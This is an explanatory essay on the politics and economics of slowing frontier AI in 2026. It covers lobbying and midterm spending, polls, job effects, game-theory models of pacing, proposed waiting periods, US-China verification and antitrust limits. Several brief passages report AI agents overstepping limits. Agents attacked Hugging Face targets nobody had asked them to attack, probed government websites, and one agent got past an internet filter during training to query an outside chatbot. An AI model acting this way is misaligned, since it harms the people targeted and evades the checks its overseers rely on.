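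Four days before the employees' letter, a coalition of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models and to fund computing power for start-ups. They also defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted action against unlawful copying. Anthropic did not sign. It said it had never sought a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

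Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia and the cloud companies sell computing power no matter who makes the best model, and software companies want cheap models to build on. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own shares in many start-ups, so they gain more than a frontier developer does when followers catch up quickly.

OpenAI backed the open-weights letter as a company, while its chief scientist signed the other letter. The two positions are compatible as long as open models stay well behind the frontier. If they catch up, any limit on frontier models would have to cover them too. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) criticizes both letters for not addressing who should own AI or whether the public may refuse it.

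### Money and votes

Lobbying disclosures show how quickly AI companies built up their political operations. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. The disclosures list bills and topics but not which side a company took.

Election spending grew even faster. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025 and says it had raised $125 million by the end of that year (*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, HR NEWS, 2026). Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules. The table combines figures from *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) and *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million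 Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a congressional primary. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone doesn't explain the result. Both networks then largely avoided competitive races. The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election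 races.

Both networks depend on a few rich donors, as Olson would expect, so polls are better evidence of what the public wants than their contest is. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% in August 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It was still 50% in June 2025, although AI had improved greatly by then. Opinion seems to have responded more to one conspicuous product than to the steady progress that followed.

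In an April and May 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted development as fast as possible even with fewer rules. The 80% might have been lower if the question had mentioned drawbacks such as falling behind China.

In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Polls before the election found that voters did not rank AI among their most important issues. People may rate an issue as important when a pollster asks about it by name and still care more about prices.

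Data centres gave people who felt this scattered unease something local to oppose. A new data centre can affect a town's electricity bills and landscape, so residents have much more at stake in it than the average voter has in a federal AI bill. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats in Texas and Ohio also campaigned on the issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the swing was national, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

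The new majority may still find it hard to pass a law. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees. Fast progress makes delay more valuable to opponents of regulation. If they hold up a bill for one two-year Congress, METR's time horizon will double six times at today's pace before the next one can try again. But fast progress also increases the risk that an accident in the meantime will bring a harsher law.

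Some campaigners already want a ban on superintelligent AI. In September, after the summer's incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban it permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Most of the employees' letter is compatible with rapid progress, so if its signatories formed a coalition with supporters of a ban, the coalition could easily split once Congress had to agree on the wording of a bill.

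### Do calls for restraint serve the leading companies?

David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-model developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, says a freeze would let today's leader dominate the market. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best American ones. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (NPR, 2026), Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says a privately agreed slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of a few labs. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

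Investors and start-up founders had already made much the same charge when President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, according to Press Herald's *Big Tech wants AI regulation. The rest of Silicon Valley is skeptical* (2023). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the outside evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic, which is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

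Amodei replied on X that people need not choose between regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and wide distribution without regulation. Lawfare reports that he has also said rules should exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

Whether the critics are right depends on which developers a slowdown applies to. If every developer has to stop, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind. If only the frontier companies have to stop, the institute can catch up, though this might take more than six months because it would have fewer new discoveries to copy.

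Compliance costs work in a similar way. A $50 million safety programme would consume half the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter pace. Like Anthropic's legislative proposal, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, uses size thresholds to spare smaller companies this burden. It requires continuous outside assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse, acknowledges the thresholds but warns that too few assessors may qualify. Long waits for assessment would hurt developers at today's pace of AI progress, but they would affect the largest developers rather than start-ups.

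Anthropic's lobbying doesn't fit well with the charge that it wants heavy regulation to keep out rivals. Common Dreams (2026) reports that, according to Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, the company has promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and make it harder for the government to block dangerous models. Support for that bill fits better with a company that wants few limits on itself. However, Anthropic has also given about $40 million to a group that campaigns for stricter rules.

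Researchers at the AI Futures Project fear another kind of capture, in which regulators can't tell which models are dangerous and officially approve risky projects. The critics' case is stronger against a private agreement or a freeze on everyone than against rules that apply only to the largest developers. But the danger a company warns about may be real even if the company profits from a slowdown.

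### Would sudden job losses organise workers?

Suppose a company wants to cut 12% of its staff. If 2% leave voluntarily each month, it can shrink by 1% a month for a year by replacing only half of them. Nobody is dismissed, so the staff have no obvious reason to protest. To make the same cut in one month, the company has to dismiss 10% of its staff, and everyone who remains can see that they might be next.

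British coal miners responded differently to gradual and sudden job losses. The number of miners fell from about 600,000 in 1960 to under 300,000 in 1970 without a national strike over closures. In March 1984 the state coal company announced that it would close 20 pits with the loss of 20,000 jobs, and most miners went on strike for a year. Speed wasn't the only difference, because other jobs were much easier to find in the 1960s. A sudden threat can also unite workers without giving them more bargaining power. The miners lost, partly because the government had stockpiled coal.

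Workers do better if they organise before machines can replace them. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days, and their new contract limits automation and raises pay by 62% over six years. Video-game actors struck for almost 11 months in 2024 and 2025 before they won rules on consent for digital copies of their voices and bodies. Unions have had less success with legislation. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a union-backed bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

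Dockworkers and actors already had strong unions, but most office workers whose jobs AI could perform have no union. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and the share is lower in finance and technical services.

So far, studies have found neither mass job losses nor proof that workers are safe. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used American payroll records to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. Employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, while older workers in the same jobs did much better. An August 2026 update put the young workers' employment 19% below that of their peers but found no widespread displacement. The comparison accounts for company-wide shocks, but it can't fully rule out other causes, such as a correction after the tech industry's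 2021 hiring boom.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. Both findings can be true, because the Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, whereas young Americans may be struggling to get their first one. The Danish data also predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so they provide little evidence about the effects of faster progress.

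If companies mainly hire fewer beginners because of AI, the people who lose out are especially hard to organise. They do not share a workplace, cannot strike without a job and often cannot know that AI is the reason they did not get an offer. They can still vote, so slow job losses may affect elections long before they lead to strikes.

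## Slowing down on purpose

AI developers can choose to slow down. In 2026 the two leading ones held back some of their work and called for limits on the whole industry. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### When restraint pays

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike Gan's racing model, firms watch each other and can change their speed at any moment. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest they can go), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the highest capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant rate g, which is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a yearly hazard h of a disaster that would permanently end both firms'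 profits. The hazard may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, but the model is easiest to follow if h is constant.

Firm 1 earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose both start exactly at the threshold and discount future profits at r a year. If they pace, they advance only as fast as safety does, and each firm's future is worth this many years of its current profit:

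1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race for ever, it is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard works like an extra discount on everything the firms would earn later. Pacing is worth more to them if

h > (1 − g)(α − β)

If α − β = 0.05, g = 0.4 and r = 0.15, pacing is worth 7.7 years of current profit. Racing would be worth ten years if it were harmless, but a hazard of 3% a year reduces that to 7.7, so above 3% the firms are jointly better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh keep the top speed fixed, but if it doubled and safety advanced no faster than before, the same calculation shows that the firms would be better off pacing only above a hazard of 8% a year.

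These figures show when the firms would be better off pacing together, but they might still race beyond that point. With a constant hazard, pacing becomes an equilibrium exactly when it starts to benefit them. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − g)α, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to a rival that keeps going. The table adds the assumption that α = 0.10 and β = 0.05.

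| Possible equilibrium | Yearly hazard, original top speed | Yearly hazard, doubled top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | below 3% | below 8% |
| Racing or pacing | 3–6% | 8–16% |
| Only pacing | above 6% | above 16% |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to. A danger of 5% a year is enough to make pacing possible at the original speed of development, but far too little at double that speed. Faster development might also increase the danger by taking firms further above the threshold, which would favor pacing.

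Pacing also gets harder to start the longer firms wait. With a hazard of 4% and the original top speed, two evenly matched firms already above the threshold benefit from pausing only if safety will catch up within about 16 months. If it needs longer, the lost growth and continuing danger outweigh the benefits of the pause, so the firms keep racing.

The leader also has to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader holds back while a firm that is behind races until it draws level. An American company might let an American rival catch up this way, but Washington would find it much harder to let China do so.

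Firms have more reason to cheat if they can hide their progress, because they can build up a lead before their rivals respond. On the figures above, with a hazard of 4%, pacing holds if firms reveal a system within about three years of building it. At 3.1%, the limit is about three months, and above 6%, pacing holds however long they wait. In this version of the model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so this version understates the danger of hidden systems.

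### What the companies promised and did

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that attack, in which the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

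Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of AI agents. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

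Some of the steps that followed were only proposals.

| Step | Made public | State of things in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | September | Under way, but with less access than employees have |
| OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | September | OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run | October | Start moved from November to January |
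| 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones | 30 November | Announced as an experiment |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every frontier developer | 30 November | A proposal for Congress |

Press Trust of India reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that the pause came after an agent got past an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI says it stopped "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Any ground it lost didn't keep it from the frontier for long, since in early December Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

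Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, when the model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems. Dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work, and over 100 more were due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

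Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. At the current pace, METR's time horizon grows by about a quarter in six weeks. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for one company, but a small part of the year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

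Outsiders also have to take the dates on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Its sales continued in the meantime, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, before it paused further general releases.

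Embedded evaluators could check claims like these, but only if they have enough access. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of the "employee-like access" they promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

### How much a waiting period would slow progress

The second essay, published on 30 November, proposes that Congress require companies to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of selling it. The power to block dangerous models, which Amodei had proposed in June, would apply to training as well as use if capability passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

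The most direct proposal for limiting speed is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A fixed wait reduces the pace of development more when development is faster. If a company builds a new frontier model every six months, and each one depends entirely on help from the last, a 60-day wait stretches the cycle to eight months and cuts the pace by a quarter. If AI had shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would stretch it to three months and cut the pace by two-thirds.

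Research would continue during the wait because the company could still use its previous model, which is usually only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of take-off. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. On these estimates, Amodei's proposed rule would fall far short of the year or two he considers useful.

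The rule also depends on who decides what it covers. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and other safety research from its 14 days, and for now Anthropic itself decides whether a project improves safety or capability. Much of the work could do both. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also more useful for research. A company could also divide its progress into updates too small to count as a new frontier model.

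### What a speed limit would measure

Any limit on the pace of AI needs a measure of capability that rival companies will accept. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words.

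OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own perplexity figures in November, although they help competitors see its progress. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who prefers this measure to counting compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on chips would miss those gains, but perplexity should pick up some of them.

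But perplexity measures only pretraining. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although OpenAI had learned to build reasoning models in between. A speed limit based on perplexity would have registered hardly any progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders can't check.

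In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that didn't. Anthropic wants these questions settled by law, while OpenAI wants developers to agree on standards. OpenAI's plan could start before a law would, but a company under pressure could also abandon it sooner.

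### If the United States slowed down alone

American companies and officials often argue that a slowdown would let China catch up. President Trump has cited this danger to argue for lighter rules. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump also rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down quite a lot without losing its lead. It considers two ways to slow down. In the first, the government restricts what companies can use, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI in AI research. The United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A large cut in compute therefore delays progress by a relatively short time.

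By IFP's figures, if American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose only one of the four doublings behind their estimated 13-month advantage, or a little over three months. Because distillation lets Chinese developers recover half of that advantage, the gap between the two countries would shrink from about six and a half months to about five.

That calculation assumes a single cut, after which both sides' compute grows equally fast. If the US instead froze its compute while China's doubled every year, the whole American advantage would be gone in four years. The safety of a one-sided slowdown therefore depends on whether American compute keeps growing and how fast China can add chips under export controls.

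In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies build at their usual speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Elon Musk expects something like this. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If fast following saves Chinese developers six months and American companies hold their models back for six more months, the Chinese developers would be learning from models about six months older. The gap between them might stay the same or even widen. But capability would keep growing inside the American companies, so this wouldn't be pacing, and it wouldn't help with dangers that begin before release.

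ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on its estimate of how much Chinese developers gain from following. They seem to have copied most in coding, which complicates the case for a slowdown because coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Companies can hide a model's reasoning from its users, but a coding agent's actions, such as editing files and running tests, remain visible. Code is also easy to check, so a follower can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning.

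Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, approaches the same question with a model of one leading and one following country. The follower's capability F_B grows through its own research and through copying from the leader, whose capability is F:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)

Here δ (delta) is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, about 11% in Gan's example. The follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from copying. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It would need less than eight at its starting speed, but it slows down because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks. The leader can therefore pause alone for longer than its lead before the follower catches up, but not indefinitely.

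In Gan's model, if the follower keeps racing, a rule that makes the leader wait before using new AI models in its research lowers the risk of a catastrophe caused by the leader but raises the risk for the world as a whole. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the take-off, when both countries' systems are most capable and the follower can draw level. In this example, the follower is assumed to learn about safety half as fast as the leader, and the result would be weaker if it learned faster.

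Amodei proposes slowing the follower too. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres and act against distillation. In Gan's model, slowing either the follower's research or its copying gives the leader more time before the follower catches up. Slowing the follower may also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

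### Checking an agreement while chips pile up

If the United States and China both slowed down, neither would have to give up its position. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", as Gan describes it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause each country declares its compute. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in places the inspectors have checked.

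Each side would still gain by advancing in secret, so the agreement holds only if the other side would find out in time to respond. Gan's second model estimates how long it would have. At the start of a pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen capability. But both countries keep adding chips, which in the model doubles their compute every six months. After two years the follower has 16 times as much compute, which makes its own research four times as fast, because quadrupling compute only doubles its speed. It could then catch up in 5.7 months, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

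With less time to respond, each country has to watch the other more closely, which costs more. In Gan's example, watching closely enough to deter a secret advance stops being worth the cost when the response time falls below 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause. Joint commitments to safety research, if inspectors can verify them, extend the limit to about 25 months. The agreement can't work even at the start if monitoring costs twice as much, and halving the cost lets it last almost 32 months, still short of the 60 that Plan A needs.

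Gan had to assume what each country gains from the agreement and what monitoring costs, so the exact dates mean little. The model also leaves out the risk that inspectors may learn things that weaken the country they inspect, which has made arms control rare. But regardless of the exact numbers, a treaty that limits training while letting chips pile up gets harder to enforce every month. Capping the number of chips would slow this down, though it would also limit the compute available for hospitals, businesses and safety research.

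The two governments are a long way from any of this. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, Axios reported. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, and it would give officials practice in discussing the subject, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

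### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Competing American companies can't freely agree to build less. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly delay their products look much like a cartel that limits supply. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that it couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

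Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A voluntary accord at the White House would give developers little legal protection if they used it to set a common pace. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse an agreement to raise prices by showing that government employees had known about it and tolerated it.

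Companies can lawfully slow down in several ways. Each may decide to do so on its own, even if it expects its rivals to follow. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down this way, each watching the other without signing an agreement. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all, and Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules. Common testing standards are easier to defend than common release dates, because companies can still compete to meet the standard first. Amodei wants companies to develop such standards while they wait for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

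Antitrust law protects the public from the harm that a private agreement to slow down could do, such as leaving customers paying more for older models. The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to letting the industry regulate itself when the company calling for restraint is ahead.

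### What delay costs

If AI is going to cure diseases, delaying it means more people will die before the cures arrive. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will eventually die. He argues that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth taking if we count only the interests of people who already exist. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

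We can roughly estimate how much a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to save lives on balance. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, which is extremely optimistic, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. A year's delay would then have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research might lower it by one point, which is barely enough. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths at first, a reduction of just over 0.07 points would be enough. Anyone who also counts the lives of future generations will accept much longer delays.

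The economist Charles Jones weighed economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as they value the extra 10% more than avoiding a 1% chance of death. They do if a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, however, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

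How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being, they should continue for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks somewhat faster, they should stop after four or five years, at a risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI helps them live longer.

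In this version the danger per year is fixed, so waiting doesn't make AI any safer. Amodei argues for pacing on the grounds that waiting does make it safer. A year's delay could be worth far more than the lost growth if researchers learn to control more capable models, but it would waste both growth and lives if they learn nothing. The 14-day wait and the six-week delay are therefore best judged by what researchers do with the time, and the 18,000 security fixes are at least some evidence that Anthropic used it.

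### Slowing down or stopping

Some critics think pacing accepts far too much danger. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing a speed of about 50. After reading the second essay, he changed that to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Even if six more generations of models were needed and each 14-day wait delayed all progress, the waits would add only 12 weeks.

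Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, wrote in response to the same essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). OpenAI gives this position some support in its own essay, where it accepts that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. But it concludes that developers need limits that can rise as safety methods improve, while Casar and Sanders want a permanent limit.

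They disagree mainly about whether safety can keep improving. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, supporters of a ban expect g to fall to zero at some level of capability, because people will never learn to control anything more intelligent. If they are right, pacing means stopping at that level for good. If g stays above zero, a permanent ban gives up benefits that a patient society could have had safely. Nobody can measure g for systems that don't exist yet, so a limit that lawmakers could lift on good evidence would be easier to defend than a permanent ban or a fixed wait.

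A ban would also need everything that an agreement on pacing needs, including inspections that keep working as computers improve, and would need it permanently. Banning superintelligence also requires a way to tell in advance which training run will produce it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Only the first argument depends on what other countries do, so Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound everyone.
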